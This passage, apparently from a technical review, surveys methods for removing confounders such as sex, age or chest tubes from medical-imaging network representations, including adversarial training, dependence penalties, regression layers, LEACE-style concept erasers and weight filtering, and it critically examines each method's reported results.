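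The method needs C for the scans used in steps 2 and 3, and Y only for those in step 1. It therefore suits hospitals that have many scans but few labels. Training took 1.53 seconds per batch instead of 0.88, and each additional confounder requires two more losses.

### An adversary that compares patients with the same label

A year earlier, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, had built the real association between confounder and label into the method itself. The adversary in their confounder-free network (CF-Net) outputs a prediction Ĉ, and training solves

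$$\min_{\text{features, diagnosis}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_Y + \lambda\,\mathrm{corr}^2(C, \hat{C})$$

The correlation is computed only among patients with the same label, or in a sample where the label Y and the confounder C are unrelated. Training adjusts the adversary to maximize this correlation and the feature layers to minimize it.

Using a correlation allows C to be continuous, such as age. If no function of R correlates with C, then the average of C is the same for every value of R. This makes R and C independent if C is a yes-or-no confounder, but not necessarily if C is age, because R could still separate middle-aged patients from a mixture of young and old patients with the same average age.

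Their first task was to detect HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were six years older on average, and HIV also speeds up the ageing of the brain. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the adversary only on the healthy group, where signs of ageing are unrelated to the disease. This training aims for half of conditional independence, R ⊥ C | Y=0. If that condition held exactly, the false positive rate would be the same at every age, but the true positive rate could still vary.

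The second task was to identify the sex of 674 adolescents from brain scans. The confounder was a score for pubertal development, which was higher in the girls. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two classes) in per cent. The matched cases are a subset in which the confounder has the same distribution in both classes.

| Task | Test cases | Ordinary training | CF-Net |
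|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | All | 71.6 | 74.1 |
| HIV | Matched for age | 68.4 | 74.2 |
| HIV | Matched, younger | 59.7 | 69.0 |
| HIV | Matched, older | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| Sex | All | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Sex | Matched for puberty score | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| Sex | Early puberty | 79.5 | 87.8 |
| Sex | Later puberty | 90.6 | 93.0 |

CF-Net helped most where the confounder caused the ordinary network to make errors. Because most young people in the training data were healthy, the ordinary network detected only 36% of the younger HIV patients, compared with 63% for CF-Net. When a new adversary learned to predict age from each network's finished representations, its predictions for healthy people had a correlation of 0.95 with their actual age for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CF-Net.

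The results for sex depend heavily on which group is used to train the adversary. The figures in the table come from training it on boys only. Training it on girls only reduced matched accuracy to 84.3%, and training it on everyone reduced it to 83.3%, which is worse than no removal. Zhao and colleagues explain that the boys covered the full range of puberty scores, while few girls had low scores. That is reasonable, but it means that someone has to choose the group well, and a poor choice lowers matched accuracy by about four points.

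In the third task, they estimated bone age from 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, with sex as the confounder because the boys were 16 months older on average. Bone age (Y) is continuous, so they could not hold it fixed. They drew 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls with matching ages between 75 and 175 months, and trained the adversary on these. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months. Without the matching, the error stayed close to that of ordinary training.

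These experiments date from 2020. The MRI networks were small, and their input scans were reduced to 64 points along each side. All the test cases came from the same collections as the training cases. A matched subset simulates a population in which C and Y are unrelated, but testing on it does not measure performance at a new hospital.

Adversarial training is less effective when there are several confounders to remove at once. In *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models*, Vento, Zhao and colleagues (2022) classified 1,262 brain scans into four groups: healthy, HIV, mild cognitive impairment, and HIV with cognitive impairment. They tried to remove information about site, sex and age. With batches of 20 scans, adversarial training reduced average accuracy across the groups from 48.8% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It removed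 much of the site information but barely reduced the correlation between predictions and age, from 0.43 to 0.41.

Vento and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to training several adversarial components. It could also come from a lack of overlap in diagnoses across the three sites, since one had no HIV patients and another had no patients with cognitive impairment alone. An adversary that compares everyone would have to remove much of the information about HIV to hide the site.

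### Penalties on dependence

A designer can avoid the contest with an adversary by measuring the dependence between R and C with a fixed formula and adding it to the task loss. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of R in two groups:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[k(R_1, R_1')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(R_0, R_0')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(R_1, R_0)]$$

Here R₁ and R₁′ are the representations of two random women, R₀ and R₀′ those of two random men, and k is a measure of similarity, usually

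$$k(r, r') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

MMD is thus large if two people of the same sex tend to have more similar representations than a woman and a man do. With this choice of k, MMD is zero only if the distributions of women's and men's representations are identical.

Training then minimises L_Y + λ MMD². The penalty targets marginal independence if it is computed over all patients, and conditional independence if it is computed separately for the ill and the healthy and summed. The conditional version needs both labels for every case. The width σ has to suit the data, because MMD compares little more than the averages of the two groups when σ is very large, and all patients look equally dissimilar when it is very small. The estimate also becomes noisy when a batch contains few patients of each kind, as probably happened with Makar and D'Amour's conditional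 penalty.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion extends the idea to confounders with many values, such as age. It checks whether patients who are similar in C also tend to be similar in R. Distance correlation makes much the same comparison using distances instead of similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mutual information measures how much knowing R reduces the uncertainty about C. It has no simple formula for a network's features, so the usual method, MINE, trains another network to distinguish real pairs of R and C from pairs in which the two come from different patients. The better this network does, the higher the estimate. But the estimate is only a lower bound on the true value, and a weak estimator can give a low value even when R and C are strongly dependent, just as a weak adversary can fail to detect that dependence.

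A common design splits the representation into one part that predicts Y and another that predicts C, and penalises dependence between them. Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) used mutual information as the penalty on medical images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several such penalties with an adversary. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as the confounder. In the training data, 95% of the men and 5% of the women had the condition (α = 19), and in the hardest test set the proportions were reversed.

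The table shows the AUROC on that test set, how accurately a classifier could identify sex from the part of R meant for the diagnosis (guessing gives 50%), and the training time. In the last row, rebalancing means sampling the rare combinations of Y and C more often.

| Method | AUROC, association reversed | Sex identified from R | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
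| Adversary with gradient reversal | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |

The poor result for MMD is weak evidence about MMD as defined above, because Müller and Berens used it to compare the distributions of the two parts of R, which does not test whether the parts are independent. If the two parts were exact copies, this penalty would be zero even though each part fully determined the other.

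Distance correlation measures dependence, but at α = 19 the penalty conflicts with the task because one part of R has to predict the disease and the other sex, which are strongly associated in the training data. Rebalancing removes this association and therefore the conflict, as in the best variant of Makar and D'Amour. It also accounts for much of the improvement, since rebalancing without any penalty gave an AUROC of 0.84. The penalty's clearer effect was to reduce how often a classifier could identify sex, from 67% to 54%.

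MINE's success without rebalancing is surprising. Because of the same conflict, it cannot have reached the marginal independence that its penalty is meant to enforce. The classifier's 52% was measured on test data in which disease and sex are unrelated, where conditional independence would be expected to give such a result. The network may have reached a useful compromise between the two losses, but the method doesn't guarantee this elsewhere. Dependence was also far easier to estimate than in a representation with hundreds of numbers, because each part of R had only two.

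### Regressing the confounder out of the features

Statisticians often correct measurements for age or sex by linear regression before they analyse them. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, turned this into a network layer, MDN. For each feature R_j, the layer fits

$$R_j = C\beta_C + Y\beta_Y + \varepsilon$$

by least squares and passes on R_j − Cβ_C. The label is in the regression so that the layer does not also subtract the part of C that reflects the disease.

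In the worked example, the sign T appears in two thirds of the women and one third of the men, so a regression on sex alone would subtract 1/3 from every woman's value of T. When the regression also includes the diagnosis, the coefficient of sex is zero, because T is independent of sex given the diagnosis, and the layer leaves T unchanged. The layer therefore targets a linear form of conditional independence, in which the average of each feature depends only on the label.

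This fails if the linear model is wrong. Suppose that being a woman raises a feature's value among the ill and lowers it by the same amount among the healthy. In a balanced sample, the fitted coefficient of sex would be zero and the layer would remove nothing. The layer also leaves differences in the spread of a feature, which later layers can use. Lu and colleagues suggest that applying MDN after several layers may gradually remove such nonlinear effects.

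MDN needs both the label Y and the confounder C in training. For each new patient, it drops the label term but still needs C to calculate how much to subtract. If C is the hospital, a new hospital has no fitted coefficient, so the layer cannot correct its scans.

Small training batches are a practical problem because a regression on a few dozen patients gives unreliable coefficients. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on artificial images in which one set of bright spots was the real sign and another spot was the confounder. The brightness of each ranged from 1 to 4 in one class and from 3 to 6 in the other. A classifier can only guess where the ranges overlap, which is a third of each range, so the best accuracy without the confounder is 1 − ½ × ⅓ = 83.3%. A classifier that also uses the confounder can reach 1 − ½ × ⅑ = 94.4%, because it has to guess only when both brightnesses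 fall in the overlap.

Ordinary training reached 94.1% accuracy, so the network evidently used the confounder. With MDN after every layer but the last, accuracy was 89.5% with batches of 200 images, 82.8% with 1,000 and 83.4% with 2,000. MDN removed the confounder only with the larger batches, and few groups can fit 1,000 brain scans into a computer's memory at once.

On real scans, MDN improved accuracy modestly. Lu and colleagues classified patients from one hospital into the same four groups as Vento and colleagues, after adding training scans from two other sites. Balanced accuracy was 47.5% with MDN and 45.6% with batch normalization, a standard layer that ignores confounders. MDN raised the share of healthy people classified correctly from 10% to 42%, but lowered the share of patients with HIV alone classified correctly from 62% to 32%.

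Vento and colleagues' penalty approach, P-MDN, adds the regression error to the training objective, so it learns the coefficients gradually over all the batches. On their 1,262 scans, P-MDN's accuracy was between 50.7% and 51.9% at every batch size they tried, while MDN's fell from 46.2% with 240 scans per batch to 41.2% with 20.

### The recursive version

Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, returned to exact regression but updated it one patient at a time. Their layer, R-MDN, uses recursive least squares, a method from the 1960s. Let the vector v list a patient's confounders, label and a constant 1, let r be the value of one feature, and let β be the current coefficients. The layer also stores a matrix S, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Each new patient changes both:

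$$g = \frac{S v}{1 + v^\top S v}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + g\,(r - v^\top \beta), \qquad S \leftarrow S - g\,v^\top S$$

The term in brackets is the error in predicting this patient's feature, and g determines how far that error moves the coefficients. Early patients move them much more than later ones do. The coefficients thus draw on all the patients so far, whatever the batch size. But the network changes during training, so the stored sums include outdated features that earlier versions computed. Shah and colleagues report that the resulting estimates are reliable in practice, but they do not prove it.

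They repeated the test on artificial images, with 100 runs for each setting. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy was from the ideal 83.3%.

| Images per batch | 2 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| MDN | 8.1 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| P-MDN | 4.7 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| R-MDN | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

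R-MDN is clearly better with small batches, where MDN fails. P-MDN does well on average at some batch sizes, but its results vary widely between runs.

The medical results are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues trained networks to identify sex from 10,686 brain scans of children aged 9 and 10, again with pubertal development as the confounder. Accuracy was 86.9% with ordinary training, 85.1% with R-MDN and 81.6% with an adversary. R-MDN reduced the gap in accuracy between boys and girls from 2.9 to 0.2 percentage points. With ordinary training, the squared distance correlation between R and the puberty score was only 0.022 among girls and 0.013 among boys, so there was little to remove. R-MDN lowered these values to 0.009 and 0.010, while MDN, with the largest batch that fitted in memory (128 scans), raised them to 0.062 and 0.033.

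Networks with R-MDN were also trained on data that arrived in stages, as in a study that runs for years. One dataset had 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, with older patients in the later stages. Placing R-MDN only near the end of the network reduced the squared distance correlation with age from 0.086 to 0.048, and accuracy from 71% to 69%. Placing it in every block as well reduced accuracy to 55% or less. Performance on earlier stages seemed to improve, but the variation was larger than the gain. The experiment's closest test of a new population was the next stage, before the network had trained on it, and performance there fell from 0.51 to 0.40.

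The results were better on 3,880 scans from an Alzheimer's study, where age and sex were the confounders. R-MDN reduced the squared distance correlation from 0.25 to 0.09 among patients with Alzheimer's disease and from 0.20 to 0.05 among healthy people. A network trained on scans from 2010 and earlier also did better on scans from later years with R-MDN than without it.

Shah and colleagues argue that higher accuracy can be a sign of "cheating" with the confounder, so a small loss of accuracy need not count against R-MDN. This can be checked with the artificial images, where accuracy has a known limit of 83.3%. Real scans have no such known limit, and a drop from 86.9% to 85.1% could equally mean that the layer removed some of the signs the network was supposed to use.

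## How is a confounder erased from a finished representation?

All the methods so far act while the network is training. Many hospitals will take a large network that someone else has trained, keep its weights fixed, and train only a small classifier on its representations. A designer can then add an eraser, a fixed function that edits every representation before it reaches the classifier. Fitting the eraser requires recorded values of C, but no access to the network's weights.

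### From group means to repeated projection

The simplest edit subtracts the average for a patient's group from that patient's representation. If the confounder C is sex, women and men then have the same average representation, but the subtraction requires knowing C for every new patient. A projection doesn't require this, because it removes the same direction from every patient's representation.

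Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, chose the directions with a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict C from R. Its output depends on R only through the weighted sum wᵀR.
2. Delete that component by replacing R with R − w(wᵀR)/(wᵀw), which makes the classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the more common value of C.

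The first test used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. After 35 rounds of erasure, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

In the worked example, the sign T, the confounder C and the diagnosis Y each equal +1 or −1 (+1 for a patient who has the sign, a woman, and an ill patient), and the representation is R = (T, C). The best linear classifier for sex uses only the second number, so the first round leaves (T, 0). T alone still predicts sex correctly two times in three, so the second round deletes T as well and nothing remains. One round is not enough because the direction that best predicts sex is not the direction in which the group averages differ, so deleting the first does not remove the second.

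Real data can require many rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers to hide gender in BERT representations of 393,423 short biographies, which have only 768 dimensions. The accuracy of a classifier predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, while the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

That experiment already used a within-label version, which trains each round's classifier on cases that share one randomly chosen label. In the worked example, this version would stop after one round and keep T, because T carries no information about sex among the ill or among the healthy. It still reduced accuracy on real text, however. On tweets labelled happy or sad, with the writer's dialect as C, accuracy barely changed when dialect and mood were unrelated (0.76 to 0.75), but fell from 0.84 to 0.67 at α = 4. Some of the 0.84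 probably came from using dialect as a shortcut, but 0.67 is well below 0.75, so the projections seem to have deleted information about mood too.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the repeated rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the group means. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

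### Why equal means are enough

A single projection can work because a linear classifier has nothing to learn from groups with equal means. Suppose the classifier outputs η = b + wᵀR, and its loss ℓ(η, C) is convex in η, as the usual training losses are. Convexity means that the loss at an average output is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). If E[R | C] is the same for every value of C, then

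$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\eta, C)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(b + w^\top \mathbb{E}[R \mid C],\, C\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(b + w^\top \mathbb{E}[R],\, C\big)\big]$$

The last expression is the loss of a classifier that gives every patient the same output, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss.

*LEACE* (2023) proves this and also the converse, that if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess for any convex loss, the group means must be equal. The means are equal exactly when Σ_RC, the list of covariances between each feature and C, is zero.

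### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the group means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(R) = R - W^{-1} P\, W\,(R - \mathbb{E}[R]), \qquad W = \Sigma_{RR}^{-1/2}$$

Here Σ_RR is the covariance matrix of the features. The formula works in three steps:

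1. **Whitening.** Subtract the overall mean and multiply by W. The features now have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
2. **Projection.** P keeps only the component along WΣ_RC, which is the direction between the group means after whitening.
3. **Unwhitening.** Multiply by W⁻¹ to return to the original scale, and subtract the result from R.

(If some combination of features never varies, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) For a yes-or-no confounder, the formula simplifies to

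$$r(R) = R - \Sigma_{RC}\,\frac{\Sigma_{RC}^\top \Sigma_{RR}^{-1}(R - \mathbb{E}[R])}{\Sigma_{RC}^\top \Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\Sigma_{RC}}$$

The numerator of the fraction is a linear regression's prediction of C from R, minus the average of C. So LEACE in effect estimates the patient's sex from the representation and subtracts a corresponding multiple of the difference between the group means. It needs the recorded C only during fitting.

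Whitening accounts for correlations between features. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction, a common way to edit language models, is identical to LEACE when the features have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. Real features do not meet these conditions, so the two methods can give very different results. One experiment in *LEACE* erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that does not whiten. Deleting random directions left it at 0.69.

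LEACE also deletes far fewer directions than INLP. The mean representations of 18 parts of speech differ along at most 17 independent directions, so LEACE deleted 17 dimensions of a BERT representation, whereas INLP deleted 360 without completing the erasure.

On the biographies, erasing gender with LEACE lowered the accuracy of an existing profession classifier from 79.3% to 77.3% and narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE gives men and women the same mean representation overall, but their representations can still differ within a profession, and the retrained classifier probably used those differences.

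### What LEACE does to the worked example

In the ±1 coding, the covariance of T with Y is 0.50, that of C with Y is 0.67, and that of T with C is 0.33. Because C is itself one of the features, the regression predicts it perfectly, and the formula becomes

$$(T, C) - C\left(\tfrac13, 1\right) = \left(T - \tfrac{C}{3},\; 0\right)$$

Subtracting the group means would give the same result here. Each kind of patient gets a different value:

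| Patients | Ill | Healthy | T − C/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the sign | 75 | 125 | 4/3 |
| Women with the sign | 375 | 25 | 2/3 |
| Men without the sign | 25 | 375 | −2/3 |
| Women without the sign | 125 | 75 | −4/3 |

The average is zero for women (400 × 2/3 − 200 × 4/3 = 0) and for men, as the method guarantees. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear classifier can recover every patient's sex exactly. Even simply classifying everyone above zero as a woman is right for two thirds of the patients. This is consistent with the proof, which is about convex losses, not accuracy. A logistic regression fitted to these data would give everyone the same output.

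The erasure also damages T. The covariance with the diagnosis falls from 0.50 to 0.50 − (1/3)(2/3) = 0.28. A cut-off at zero still gives the same diagnoses as T, but patients are ranked less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.75 for T alone. Men with the sign now score higher than women with the sign, although only 38% of these men are ill, compared with 94% of these women. Most of the harm comes from pairs of an ill woman and a healthy man, which make up 25 of every 36 pairs of ill and healthy patients. The chance of ranking such a pair correctly falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

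### Erasing within each label

Two different things make the group means differ, and LEACE removes both. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, separate them with the law of total covariance. Let q be the share of ill patients, and let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of R with C among the ill and among the healthy. Then

$$\Sigma_{RC} = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)\,\Delta_C\,\Delta_R$$

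where Δ_C = E[C | Y ill] − E[C | Y healthy], and Δ_R is the same difference for R. The terms with c₀ and c₁ are traces of the confounder that the diagnosis does not explain. The last term exists only because the disease is more common in one group.

In the worked example, Σ_RC is (1/3, 1), the sum of (0, 5/9) within the labels and (1/3, 4/9) through the diagnosis. T covaries with sex only through the diagnosis, which is permissible, and LEACE damages T by removing this covariance.

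The equation also shows how marginal and conditional independence conflict in the linear case. Erasing the confounder over the whole population makes the left side zero, and erasing it within each label makes c₀ and c₁ zero. Doing both forces the last term to zero, so if Y and C are associated, no linear classifier can diagnose the disease from the resulting representation.

He and colleagues therefore changed the target and kept the rest of the formula. In their method, Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), P projects onto the directions Wc₀ and Wc₁ instead of WΣ_RC. Fitting it requires both Y and C, but the result is a single linear map that needs neither for a new patient. (The regression layer MDN has a similar target, but it needs C for each new patient.)

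In the worked example, c₀ and c₁ both point along (0, 1), and TC-LEACE turns (T, C) into (T, T/3). The second coordinate is now the best linear prediction of C from T, so only the clean feature remains, and its covariance with the diagnosis is still 0.50. Even a nonlinear classifier can learn nothing about sex beyond what T implies.

### TC-LEACE on chest X-rays

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the confounder was a chest tube. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so α was about 8. He et al. mainly wanted to protect privacy, by letting a hospital share representations for one purpose without disclosing the patients' treatment.

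The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table shows the AUROC for pneumothorax on patients held out from training. Rows two and three compare images of pneumothorax, without a tube in row two and with one in row three, against images that show neither.

| Classifier and comparison | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
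| Linear, pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Linear, pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Small nonlinear network, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for linear classifiers, and did about as well with representations from two other networks. Much as in the worked example, LEACE made treated patients much harder to detect than untreated ones, because it cancelled the association between tubes and disease by lowering the scores of people with tubes. The nonlinear network lost little because LEACE hides the information from linear classifiers without destroying it. For the same reason, neither eraser stopped nonlinear classifiers from detecting the tube.

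These results don't show that erasure improves diagnosis. The linear classifier did best with no erasure, even on images without tubes, so both erasers removed some real signs of the disease. Comparing images of an untreated pneumothorax with images of a tube but no pneumothorax would test the shortcut more directly, but there are only 170 images of the second kind. In each training run, TC-LEACE had only about 100 of them from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee holds only roughly for new patients.

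The benefit of TC-LEACE over LEACE depends on how strongly the label and the confounder are associated. He et al. repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, using four networks. They looked at the part of the AUROC loss that comes from comparing people with different values of C. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, where the prevalence gap averaged 0.23, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. In the middle third it made almost no difference. In the weakest third it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

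### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, an eraser by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tries to protect the task in a different way. It erases C over the whole population, as LEACE does, but also requires the covariance with the label to stay the same. For a projection matrix A, the two conditions are

$$A\,\Sigma_{RC} = 0, \qquad A\,\Sigma_{RY} = \Sigma_{RY}$$

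Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE picks the one that moves the representations least.

This sounds as if it should repair the damage that LEACE does to T. In the worked example, SPLINCE gives

$$\left(1.8\left(T - \tfrac{C}{3}\right),\; 2.4\left(T - \tfrac{C}{3}\right)\right)$$

After SPLINCE, the two coordinates have covariances of 0.50 and 0.67 with the diagnosis, the same as in (T, C). But both coordinates are multiples of T − C/3, the same quantity that LEACE leaves. SPLINCE restores the covariances by rescaling this quantity, which leaves its AUROC at 0.63.

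Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear layer retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any two projections that delete the same directions. An invertible linear map converts one projected representation into the other, and the retrained layer can absorb that map into its weights. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 with retrained linear classifiers. The conflict between the two targets also applies to SPLINCE. Because it keeps the linear task signal and erases C over the whole population, it has to leave C linearly readable within at least one label.

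The choice of projection matters in two situations. One is retraining with regularisation, which penalises large weights and so favours features on a large scale. Holstege and colleagues tested this by classifying whether biographies described professors, with gender as the confounder, on test data where profession and gender were unrelated. As the association between profession and gender in the training data became stronger, SPLINCE kept higher accuracy than LEACE, both overall and for the combination of label and gender with the lowest accuracy. They found the same pattern when detecting toxic comments, with language as the confounder.

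The choice of erasure method also matters when the final layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. Holstege and colleagues studied whether Llama models continue a sentence about a profession with "he" or "she". They wanted to erase stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (a waitress is a woman). In Llama 2 7B, each additional unit on a scale of male stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender, the multipliers were 15.71, 12.14 and 24.27. SPLINCE thus made the model depend more on factual gender than it had before erasure, which looks more like amplification than preservation. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE lowered the factual multiplier from 19.02 to 13.43, while LEACE lowered it to 7.68. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when keeping the covariance is the best choice, and that SPLINCE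 sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Nonlinear erasers

Nonlinear layers after the erased representation could recover C, as the worked example shows. One early remedy was to use a kernel to map R to a much larger set of nonlinear features and erase C linearly from those. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), this worked against classifiers that used the same kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead searches for a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, not just their means.

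*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes an eraser, Obliviator, that uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which detects nonlinear dependence. Obliviator trains a series of small networks. Each one lowers the dependence between its output and C while keeping the output dependent on the original representation, and on the task label if one is available. Between these steps, Obliviator selects functions of the output that carry useful information but are uncorrelated with C, and gives them to the next network as input.

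Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender or race to close to chance, while the best earlier methods had left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. On the biographies, erasure also reduced accuracy on profession. With BERT, it fell from roughly 80% to about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. The loss was much smaller with representations from the larger model DeepSeek when Obliviator could use the profession labels.

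On the tweets, the trade-off worsened as dialect and mood became more strongly associated. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence. A simpler explanation is that Obliviator is designed to achieve marginal independence, which necessarily reduces accuracy when the label and the confounder are associated, however good the estimate is.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, achieved a much better trade-off with an autoencoder. An encoder turns R into an erased representation Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild R from Z and the true value of C. Training minimises

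$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert R - \mathrm{dec}(Z, C)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C)$$

The decoder receives C separately, so Z only needs to contain everything else. When accuracy on gender was about 56%, close to chance, accuracy on profession was still about 74%, even though the method used no profession labels.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z keeps as much information about R as any representation independent of C can. Training may not reach this ideal. The proof also assumes that everything in R other than C is independent of C. Confounding violates that assumption, because signs of a disease that is more common in women are not independent of sex. In a simulation, small violations did only a little harm, but the assumption is least realistic when confounding is strong, which is also when erasure matters most.

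Guarantees for nonlinear erasure need other strong assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) constructs a function that erases a concept completely, but only if the representations take finitely many values and their distribution is known. That distribution is hard to estimate from few samples. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can protect against every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain C in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

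Even if this kind of erasure worked perfectly, it would make the representation marginally independent of the confounder, which is the wrong goal when the disease is more common in one group. He and colleagues conclude that protecting against nonlinear classifiers would require a nonlinear eraser that works within each label, which they do not provide.

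## Can the weights that carry a confounder be found and removed?

An eraser has to run for every new patient. Designers can instead change the network's weights so that it depends less on the confounder, but it is hard to know which of the millions of weights to change. To find out, researchers usually train the network, or a copy of it, to predict the confounder and record how the weights change.

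### Deleting the weights that respond to the confounder

Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks Improves the Prediction*, proposed a simple version called Confounder Filtering. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on Y in the ordinary way. Call the weights of its top layer φ.
2. Hold the rest of the network fixed and retrain the top layer to predict C, starting from φ.
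3. For each weight, average the size of its changes over the n steps of retraining:

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |\Delta\phi_{i,t}|$$

4. Go back to the original φ and set the weights with the largest π to zero. Wang and colleagues deleted the top 20 to 25%.

The filtered network doesn't need C for new patients. Y and C also don't have to come from the same cases, because step 1 uses only Y and step 2 uses only C. A hospital could therefore train on its own diagnoses and use images from another source to find the weights that carry scanner or sex.

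The filter works perfectly in the worked example if the representation is R = (T, C), with both coded as ±1. Ordinary training gives T a weight of log 3 ≈ 1.10 and C a weight of log 5 ≈ 1.61, which match the odds calculated earlier. The first step of retraining on sex raises C's weight and lowers T's by half as much. C's weight changes more, so the filter deletes it (here one weight in two, not one in five). The network then diagnoses from T alone, with 75% accuracy at any α.

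### Four experiments with Confounder Filtering

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on four tasks. In the two tasks with several networks, they used the same five image classifiers.

| Task | Confounder | Data | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer from CT scans | Contrast material | 25 healthy people, 69 patients | Higher for all five networks |
| Outlining the heart's right ventricle | Patient's identity | 243 images of 16 patients | 94.8% → 95.7% |
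| Confusion from brain waves (EEG) | Student's identity | 10 students, 10 video clips | 73.3% → 75.0% |
| Brain tumours from scans | Sex | 100 healthy people, 120 patients | Higher for most networks, lower for VGG19 |

The lung experiment cannot show that the filter removed a confounder. The healthy scans came from a public database and had slices 1.25 mm thick. The cancer scans came from another collection, used contrast material, and had slices 3 to 6 mm thick. Any feature that identifies a scan's collection therefore predicts the diagnosis, and contrast is only one such feature. The test images came from the same two collections, so a network that recognised thick slices would do as well as one that recognised cancer. The test also included only 20 healthy images, from five people.

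The brain experiment has the same flaw. The healthy scans were MR angiograms, which show blood vessels, while Wang and colleagues describe the tumour scans as CT. They acknowledge that the type of scan is another confounder, but argue that the experiment can still show a relative improvement. This is doubtful, because a network could reach perfect accuracy on these data just by recognising the type of scan, so higher accuracy might only mean that it had become better at doing so.

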